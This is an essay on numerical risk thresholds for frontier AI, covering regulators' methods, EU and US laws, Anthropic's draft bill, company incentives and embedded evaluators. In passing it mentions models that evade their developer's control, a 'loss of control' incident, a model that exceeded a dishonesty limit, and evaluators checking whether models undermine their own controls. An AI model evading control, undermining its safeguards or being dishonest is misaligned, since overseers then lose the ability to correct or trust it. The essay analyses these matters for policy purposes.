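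These arguments are strong against a single figure for extinction but much weaker against SaferAI's ransomware model, in which more than a hundred attacks succeed every year and police, insurers and security companies see many of them. The disasters that AI risk thresholds usually cover, such as an attack that kills 1,000 people, fall between the two. Some steps towards them, such as password thefts or failed laboratory procedures, happen often enough to measure, but others, such as a decision to release a virus, hardly ever happen.

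The complaint about misleading precision applies to SaferAI too. Readers may assume a figure such as $102 million is accurate to three digits, when a different choice of source would have doubled it. A newspaper or board paper can easily omit the range of uncertainty and give only the middle figure.

SaferAI replies that a specific number lets people see where they disagree and can be proved wrong. If a company predicts that AI will raise damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, it has to re-examine its model, whereas a company that predicted a "significant" increase could argue indefinitely about what it meant. The *Breakthrough Journal* essay calls for similar scrutiny of the actual routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the mathematics. A risk model sets out both for inspection, unlike a person's P(doom).

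Some critics would replace the single probability with other numbers. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Georgetown research centre CSET, recommends two measures, belief and plausibility. In the standard theory, belief is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and plausibility is the share that doesn't count against it. If 10% of the evidence supports the claim that an attack will happen, 60% counts against it and 30% is uninformative, belief is 10% and plausibility is 40%. Someone with no evidence either way would report a belief of 0% and a plausibility of 100%, whereas a single probability of 50% wouldn't distinguish their lack of evidence from the known odds of a fair coin toss.

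This represents ignorance more accurately, but a regulator would still have to decide which of the two measures to compare with the limit. With a limit of 20%, the attack in the example would be acceptable if the regulator used belief but not if it used plausibility. A cautious regulator would use plausibility, and would then forbid almost anything about which there was little evidence.

### What a wide range can still decide

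A range is enough for a decision if the limit lies well outside it. In the ransomware scenario with 2025 AI, yearly damage had a 90% chance of falling between $9 million and $1.7 billion. That is clearly too high if a government would accept at most $5 million a year from such attacks, and very probably low enough if it would accept $5 billion. For a limit of $100 million, the estimate is inconclusive, and the government would need either better evidence or a rule for whether to accept the risk when in doubt.

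Estimates can also be more reliable for ranking options than for measuring each option's effect. Suppose one safeguard would stop half of all attempts and another would stop a tenth, for the same cost. The first is the better choice whether there is 1 gang or 40, because the number of gangs multiplies the damage by the same factor under either safeguard. This is also why WASH-1400 could direct attention to small leaks while its estimate of the total risk remained in doubt.

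Some rankings are less reliable than this. A developer choosing between work on biological and cyber safeguards can't cancel the number of attackers out of the comparison, since the two dangers involve different people. Wisakanto and colleagues' broad bands of likelihood would help if one danger came out several bands above the other. But if each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 200, a gap of one tenfold band would be very little evidence that one danger is more likely than the other.

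Applying a risk threshold also requires an estimate of total risk that can be compared with a fixed number, which a ranking does not provide. The sceptics' objections are therefore most serious for this use, the one advocates of thresholds care about most.

### What would settle the dispute

For common harms, researchers could settle much of this question within a few years. They would publish dated predictions of things that outsiders can count, such as ransom payments by small companies next year, each with a range meant to contain the answer 90% of the time. If the ranges were that reliable, about eight of nine independent predictions should come true, and the chance of five or fewer coming true would be less than 1%. Five or fewer would therefore be strong evidence that the ranges were unreliable. Predictions for the same year are not fully independent, so a convincing test would need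 several years and more scenarios.

Such a test would detect only large effects. One survey that SaferAI used put the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack at $2.8 million in 2024 and $1.5 million in 2025. With swings of that size, researchers wouldn't notice if AI had raised the damage by a fifth, though a tenfold rise would be hard to miss. They would also have to record how far defences had improved, because if damage stayed the same, AI might not have helped attackers, or it might have helped defenders just as much.

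A second test, which wouldn't require waiting for any harm, would be to have two teams with different experts estimate the same scenario separately and compare their results. If their totals differed by a factor of 100, a company could choose whichever team suited it. Similar inconsistency among banks' own models led the Basel Committee to withdraw them. Agreement wouldn't prove the teams right, since they might share mistaken assumptions, but without it a numerical limit could hardly be fair to the companies it applied to.

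Neither test can confirm an estimate for a rare catastrophe. If the true yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99.9%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore give almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other, though the first is ten times the second.

Researchers could at most check individual steps that lead to a catastrophe. They could measure how much an AI helps novices in a laboratory, how often safeguards fail against determined users, and how quickly companies detect a break-in. They could then check whether experts had predicted these results accurately. Accurate predictions would justify more trust in the overall estimate of likelihood, provided that the unmeasured steps, especially how many people would attempt an attack, accounted for little of the uncertainty. For a biological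 attack, they currently account for a large part of it.

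## Who decides how much risk is acceptable, and what the laws ask

Even a perfectly reliable risk estimate would not determine how much risk is acceptable. Regulators in other industries have used several methods to decide how much risk to allow, and these methods would produce very different limits for AI.

### Three ways to choose a limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reviews other industries and finds three main methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can look at the risks people already accept, copy a limit from somewhere else, or weigh costs against benefits.

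The first method starts from everyday activities such as driving. Road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year, or roughly 1 in 8,500. If AI were allowed to pose the same risk to everyone in the world, it could kill nearly a million people a year. But most victims of an AI-enabled attack would not have chosen the risk, as drivers do. The engineer Chauncey Starr argued in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. Dividing the worldwide figure by 1,000 would still allow nearly 1,000 deaths a year, equivalent to one major attack.

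People's behaviour is also doubtful evidence of what they approve of. Many people drive because they have no other way to get to work. Using a chatbot doesn't mean agreeing that a stranger may use it to plan an attack.

Regulators can instead ask how much risk society accepts from an industry with similar benefits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal because both generate electricity, but AI has no such obvious counterpart.

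Most regulators appear to have copied existing limits, according to Koessler and colleagues, so many cap an individual's risk of death at 1 in a million per year. This works for a factory with a few thousand neighbours, but AI could put people all over the world at risk. If each of 8 billion people faced a 1 in a million yearly risk, 8,000 would die in an average year. A regulator who wanted to copy a limit for AI would have to use one for accidents that kill many people at once, and those limits vary enormously.

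Very few regulators have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. The main exception is shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit an activity must provide to outweigh the risk of one death. They measured benefit by company revenue and took the ratio of benefit to risk from aviation, which has good accident statistics and an excellent safety record.

Suppose airlines earn about $1 trillion in revenue a year and about 500 people die in crashes, or one death for every $2 billion. At the same rate, an AI industry with $200 billion in annual revenue would be allowed to cause an average of 100 deaths a year, equivalent to one attack every ten years that kills 1,000 people. If its revenue doubled, permitted deaths would double too. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as basic scientific advances. It would also count money earned from products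 that do little good.

| Method | Starting point | How often AI could cause an event that kills 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Risks people accept | Driving, divided by 1,000 because the risk is imposed | About once a year |
| Copying other industries | Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people | Between once in a million years and once in 100 billion years |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Aviation's deaths per dollar of revenue | About once in ten years |

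The first and last rows are illustrations, and a regulator could change either substantially by choosing another activity or measure of benefit. Both rows count only average deaths, while the limits in the middle row are for single large accidents, which regulators often treat as worse than the same number of separate deaths. Still, the rows differ so much that the choice of method could matter more than anything a developer learned about its model.

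### The same 1,000 deaths in Britain and Switzerland

A regulator who decided to copy a limit would still have to choose which one. In the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the British and Swiss figures for acceptable risk are at opposite ends of the range and differ by a factor of 100,000.

| Limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| British limits for transporting dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
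| Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

A risk 1,000 times higher than the Swiss maximum is acceptable under the British limits. A model with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing such an event would fall between the two British limits, so its operator would have to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The same risk would be 10,000 times the Swiss maximum.

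Part of the 100,000-fold difference between the Swiss and British limits may come from what each limit covers, so it probably overstates any difference in caution. If a country had 100,000 sites, each with a 1 in 100 billion yearly chance of such an accident, the chance of one somewhere in the country in a given year would be about 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues argue more generally that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer of the ways in which harm can happen. Anyone who borrows a figure for AI therefore has to check whether it applied to one site or a whole industry.

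### Judgements that the number contains

Whichever method a regulator uses, the limit depends on judgements that measurement can't settle. One is how to compare benefits with deaths. Suppose a model would speed up medical research enough to save 10,000 lives a year on average, but would also create a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected deaths are also 10,000 a year. Someone who cares only about the average would be indifferent to releasing the model, while someone who thinks a pandemic is worse than the same number of scattered deaths would reject it.

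Counting lives also leaves out whose lives they are. The patients who benefit first would probably live in rich countries, while the pandemic could kill people who have never used a computer. One response is to set a stricter limit on risks to people who are especially vulnerable or get little in return. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for risks to schools, hospitals and prisons. Another is to require the consent of the people at risk, as doctors do before an operation. Nobody could get consent from everyone a pandemic might reach, so the nearest substitute is a decision by governments that answer to them, though a single government answers only to its own citizens.

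A regulator must also decide how much weight to give the cost of safeguards. It can set a looser risk limit where safety is expensive, or follow British nuclear practice, which sets a fixed upper limit on risk and considers cost only below it. The British approach seems better suited to AI, because a looser limit would reward developers for building systems that are expensive to make safe.

The remaining judgement is which kind of mistake to avoid. A regulator may block a model that was safe or allow one that was dangerous. Suppose that blocking a safe model would cost society $10 billion in delayed benefits, and allowing a dangerous one would cost $1 trillion. The regulator should then block the model if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds:

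10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If the delay would cost $100 billion, the figure rises to about 9%. Two regulators who agree on the evidence could therefore reach opposite decisions about a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous if they disagree about the cost of waiting.

### What specialists said about who should choose

The Paris discussions of February 2025 included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, SaferAI, the non-profit Humane Intelligence and the EU's AI Office. According to the OECD's account, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to take part continuously in setting thresholds. They warned against groupthink, since people tend to prioritize the risks they know best, and against applying the same standard to every danger when the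 evidence is much better for some than for others.

Some participants argued that AI is too new and too general for limits like those in nuclear power. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its limits. The account doesn't attribute views to individuals or propose a number, so it is better evidence of which questions were open than of how many people held each view.

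The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* draws on more evidence. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

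| Who should set thresholds? | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

The statement that companies alone should set thresholds got the lowest rating in the survey. Participants also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They supported contributions from academics (1.43) and companies (1.12) more than from the general public (0.66), and some doubted that the public knows enough about the technology.

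Participants were much less sure how to justify a risk threshold. Expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis got nearly identical ratings of about 0.6, and participants were neutral about using the risks people accept in everyday life. They agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25). But they gave an average rating of 0.00 to a strict rule against companies releasing a system above the limit, mainly because they didn't trust the available risk estimates.

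Members of a panel would have the same disagreements. People from the private sector were neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else tended to favour it (0.70). The panel would need a rule for settling disagreements, and whoever wrote that rule would have much of the power to set the limit.

The researchers call their results suggestive. In the survey, they didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea, which may have implied that they were. A separate public consultation drew only 45 participants, so neither exercise shows what level of risk ordinary people would accept. Both took place well before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

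### What the EU and three American states require

The EU comes closest to requiring an estimate of how likely harm is. As Koessler and colleagues note, its AI Act requires measures against the risks of the most capable general-purpose models to "take into consideration their severity and probability". For AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, the Act requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no figure for acceptable risk.

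The details are in the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. A developer that signs the code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in numbers or in words. It must then define criteria for accepting the risk, normally as tiers based on what the model can do, and add a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. This explains why OpenAI and xAI use such similar language about tiers, margins and probability in their 2026 frameworks. The developer must justify its criteria, and the EU's AI Office can challenge them, but the code doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe.

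California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a numerical threshold for the severity of harm but not for its probability. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could pose such a risk and how they reduce it.

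The word "material" implies some minimum likelihood, but the law doesn't give one. One company could treat a yearly chance as material only if it is at least 1 in 100, while a competitor set the minimum at 1 in 10,000, and each could claim to have followed the definition. California also lets each company decide how much catastrophic risk to accept, but requires it to describe how it makes that decision and to follow that description.

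New York nearly barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The ban was in the version of the RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025. It set a risk threshold in words, so courts would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows California's law, including its severity figures.

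Illinois's SB 315 requires independent auditors to examine companies' compliance every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new requirements. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls these audits the main difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own rules, but they won't set an acceptable probability of harm if those rules lack one.

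*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers the period to June 2026, concludes that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This helps explain why the laws have the same gap as the companies' frameworks, since turning existing practice into law can hardly produce a limit that no company has adopted.

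### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". The draft would give the government this power only under narrow conditions.

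CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

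The severity figures in Anthropic's draft come from California's law, which uses them to determine which risks a company must write about. In the draft, they are part of the test for stopping a model. Fifty people is a low threshold for a catastrophe, so the government's main difficulty would be proving that the harm was "imminent". Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) adds that officials would also have to find that nothing else could prevent the harm.

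Suppose one model has a 90% chance of enabling a cyberattack next month that causes $1.1 billion in damage. Another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack within the next ten years that kills 10 million people, so the expected toll is 10,000 deaths. A court could block the first model but would probably have to leave the second on the market, because an unlikely event at an unknown date is hard to call imminent. A limit that combines probability and severity could cover both.

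Under the draft, the judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might consider it anyway, since the order is meant to prevent harm, but the omission could matter in a close case.

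Hashim also objects that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could later add a numerical limit. He does think the draft has good provisions on companies' security and on models that escape containment.

Some reactions to the draft were favorable. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, CNA reports, though he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Anthropic also had a recent reason to want limits on government power, because in June the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A government that can stop a model without a written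 standard may act too late, or against a company it dislikes, so a clear limit could protect developers as well as the public.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have started with a probability threshold either. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the June draft defined catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable" risk and used the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

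| Law or proposal | Severity | Likelihood | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No single figure | The developer must estimate it, in numbers or words | The developer, which must justify its criteria |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | The developer |
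| House discussion draft, June 2026 | The same figures | "Foreseeable" | The developer writes a safety plan, and outsiders audit it |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | The same figures | "Imminent", before the government can block a model | The developer, unless a federal court intervenes |

Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the part of its draft bill that would override state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the wording "not precise enough". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, also said it may be time to re-evaluate the severity thresholds, according to Novara Media. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

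The midterm elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, require more incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. None of these reported changes sets a maximum probability of harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects both parties to support rules for frontier models but considers their scope and timing uncertain because the president is still a Republican.

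### Whether regulators should set the number now

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to set a risk threshold. A developer's investors and customers get much of the benefit from a release, while strangers bear much of the risk, so the developer has a reason to accept more risk than those strangers would. Voters can remove a government that sets the threshold badly, but they have no such power over a company. A common limit would also keep cautious developers from losing business to reckless ones, at least within the same country.

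Companies already decide how much risk to accept each time they release a model, so waiting to set a limit doesn't avoid that decision. Koessler and colleagues argue that because a limit is hard to agree on, the work should start early, while there is time for a proper discussion.

The first argument against fixing a number now is that the risk estimates are too uncertain. If a model's yearly chance of killing 1,000 people could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the British limits would not settle whether to allow it, and the Swiss limits would forbid it. The decision would depend almost entirely on which country's limits the regulator copied, rather than on evidence about the model. It might also be impossible for any developer to show that it had met a strict limit, while a company below a loose limit could treat it as permission to stop improving safety.

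A first number can also be hard to change. California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion have spread to New York's law, the House draft, Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's framework. The computer scientist Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that his research group defined a major AI-enabled terrorist attack by the same figures because existing laws use them. If a legislature wrote "1 in 10,000 a year" into a law, others would probably copy it, whether or not anyone had justified it.

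This is a strong argument against writing a permanent number into a statute, but a weaker argument against letting a regulator set and revise the number. A regulator could begin by requiring each developer to publish the highest yearly probability it would accept for an event of a stated size, along with its estimate of the actual probability and the range of uncertainty. No one would have to agree on the right limit first. The published figures would show whether companies differ by a factor of two or 100,000, and the public could object to a specific figure. The regulator could then set an upper limit for all developers, starting with harms such as ordinary cybercrime, where there are enough cases to check the estimates.

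## Whether companies would estimate honestly and keep to a published limit

A developer that had to publish its own limit and risk estimate would have the most to gain from a low estimate, and would be under pressure to keep it below the limit. Developers mostly give technical reasons for not setting numerical limits, but incentives may matter too. A company with a limit might face lawsuits over the deaths it said it would accept, lose some freedom to decide case by case, and fall behind rivals that have no limit. Companies have spoken openly about rivals and flexibility, but their concern about lawsuits is mostly inferred.

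### Low estimates at NASA and JPMorgan

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the investigating commission, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

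NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about 1 in a million if the managers' figure was right.

Feynman suggested that NASA may have wanted to assure the government of its success so that funding would continue, or that the managers may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. If they did believe it, an organisation can underestimate a risk a thousandfold without anyone lying. NASA had no shareholders, so the problem isn't confined to companies seeking profit.

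JPMorgan had a numerical limit and a way to check it against daily results. In January 2012, credit trades by one of its units pushed the bank over its limit for Value at Risk (VaR). The bank temporarily raised the limit, and at the end of the month it adopted a new model that cut the unit's reported VaR by half, from $132 million to $66 million. The unit went on to lose at least $6.2 billion that year.

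The bank had started work on the model months before it exceeded the limit, so it didn't invent the model just to get back under. But an employee of the same unit had developed it, and a Senate investigation found that the unit had pressed for quick approval. People tend to look less hard for mistakes when they get the answer they wanted, and the bank's own inquiry found that a spreadsheet had divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably made the portfolio look half as volatile as it was.

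Both cases are strong evidence that organisations can produce badly low estimates when a high one would hurt their interests. For AI developers, the best direct evidence comes from Anthropic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that one justification for the company's 2026 policy change was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached one of the higher capability thresholds. Doing so would have required Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. This shows that the incentive existed, but not that anyone acted on it.

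### Lawsuits and flexibility

If a company said publicly that it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 1,000 people, it would help lawyers suing it after an attack. Critics can only infer that developers worry about this, because a company that did would be unlikely to say so.

California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A court could more easily establish that a company had exceeded a risk limit of "1 in 10,000" than one of "acceptable". Lawsuits could cost far more than the fines. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

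Fear of bad publicity is a less convincing explanation. The head of Anthropic has publicly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, so at least one company can tolerate the publicity from an alarming estimate. But a company can more easily predict a risk that the whole industry creates than announce how much of that risk it is willing to cause itself.

Companies are much more open about wanting flexibility. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development. Yet 10 of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to go ahead. They are fairly willing to write down the procedure, but they don't specify what standard the decision must meet. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group, and its board can reverse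 the decision.

This is good evidence that companies value their discretion, but it doesn't show why. Stelling and colleagues allow that vague language may be a practical response to technical uncertainty. Vague language also makes a broken promise hard to prove.

### Rivals that set no limit

Companies have been most open about competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if "competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar concerns.

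Several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if competitors don't have them. Williams and Freund show that Anthropic's version of this clause became broader. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the next version, the clause applied if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, but requires the company to announce the change publicly and to stay more protective than the competitor.

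Such a clause, which lets a company match a careless rival, is much easier to justify for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose five companies' models each create a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a loss-of-control disaster, or about 5 in 10,000 in total. If one company weakens its safeguards and its risk rises tenfold, the total rises to 14 in 10,000. If the other four use the clause to do the same, the total rises to 50 in 10,000, and they account for most of the increase. With misuse, an attacker can choose the least protected model, so the other four companies' safeguards may prevent very little once one company has dropped its own.

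Competition also only partly explains why few developers have adopted numerical thresholds. It gives a company a reason not to promise to stop, but the company could still publish a risk estimate, or recommend a limit for the whole industry, without promising anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for all developers that Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. Even in those recommendations, the standard is a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become "significantly more likely", with no probability given.

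### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The new policy's commitment to delay is much narrower and applies to "highly capable" models, those that could double the pace of AI progress.

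Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models have catastrophic risk under control and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither condition covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, the situation that worries Anthropic most.

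Anthropic's main justification is that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also pointed to its inconclusive tests, slow action by governments, and the chance that one company could not achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone. It cited a report on protecting models from theft, in which RAND described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

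The argument about competition is plausible, but it is also convenient for developers, since each can believe that it is the responsible one and that its own pause would help a less responsible rival. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real and conclude that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation. They also think the company could have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as requiring its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level.

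Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, although they had doubted that it would ever really pause. On balance, they prefer an honest change to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The blogger Mowshowitz takes a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reads the new policy as giving up on hard commitments, but thinks breaking them officially now shows more integrity than breaking them silently later.

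The new policy also adds regular risk reports, in which Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks from its models even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

Other companies have explained less. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear justification. They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a log of changes and the reasons for them. xAI, for instance, has twice dropped specific thresholds. Williams and Freund worry that more companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting its new reports.

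### Whether a number would have held better than words

A numerical threshold probably wouldn't have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment. If the company had promised in 2023 to pause when its models' yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths exceeded 1 in 10,000, its inconclusive biological tests might have left it with estimates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, on both sides of the limit. Its rivals would still have been close behind. A company can also revise a numerical limit as easily as a verbal one, and Anthropic issued three further versions of its policy in April and May 2026 alone.

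Companies with numerical limits didn't always keep to them. JPMorgan raised its limit and changed its model, and xAI released a programming model that exceeded its limit on dishonesty. The numbers made both breaches easy to see, and a numerical limit would also have shown how far Anthropic's position had moved. The FAA's one-in-a-billion limit has lasted for decades, but an aircraft manufacturer can't change the limit or decide for itself whether a design meets it.

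A strict limit also increases the temptation to produce a low estimate. Anthropic's February policy attached no automatic pause to the threshold for accelerating AI research, and in November the company reported reaching that threshold. This fits the idea that companies report danger more readily when doing so restricts them less. But OpenAI announced that Astra had reached "Critical" under a framework that required a halt until the company had specified safeguards. Two cases can't settle the question, especially since nobody outside the companies knows what either chose not to declare.

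### Giving the estimate to someone else

One way to reduce the temptation to underestimate risk is to have different people estimate each step of a risk model. Suppose the true yearly risk is 1 in 3,000 and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The estimate is the product of four quantities: the number of attackers, how often they try, how much the AI model helps them and how often safeguards fail. If the company estimates all four and makes each 30% too low, the result is about a quarter of the true risk (0.7^4), or 1 in 12,500, and the AI model passes. If the company estimates only one quantity, again 30% too low, and other people get the rest right, the result is about 1 in 4,300, and the AI model fails.

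Separate estimators would have helped at JPMorgan, where the unit that wanted to trade also developed the risk model. They help less if an AI company chooses them, since it can pick optimists. The company also holds most of the evidence about its model and safeguards, so separate estimators would still depend on it for test results.

Outside auditors can check that evidence, but their current tasks are narrow. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a review of whether it followed its procedures, which explicitly excludes "substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review with an estimate a thousand times too low. Seven of the 12 companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% for internal audit, and all 12 scored 0% for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Even the audits that some laws require will mostly compare a company's conduct with its own rules.

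A regulator could instead make its own estimate and compare it with the company's. Governments already do part of this work. For example, the UK AI Security Institute measured how often Astra carried out unauthorised attacks. The regulator would need enough expertise and access to question a developer's assumptions. It would also need some independence from the industry, since officials who want their country's companies to win might prefer a low risk estimate, as NASA's managers did.

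### Progress on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. The case for this is that tests of a finished model miss too much. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also don't cover how a company uses models internally or whether its monitors work.

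By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both begun, on quite different terms. The table's information on Anthropic comes from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Its information on OpenAI comes from ITPro, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

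| Company | Evaluator | Work | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto publication but can redact some categories |
| Anthropic | Accenture | Embedded evaluation, led by its AI business, Faculty | Anthropic pays for the work |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Limited reviews | Anthropic must approve publication |
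| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring | Focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Staff work on site |
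| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyses models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the promise. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Infobae reports that METR's team has company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. The exceptions include customer data and details of how the company designs its models. If Anthropic removes something from a METR report, METR may publicly state whether it thinks the removal was justified.

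Accenture is less independent. It already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

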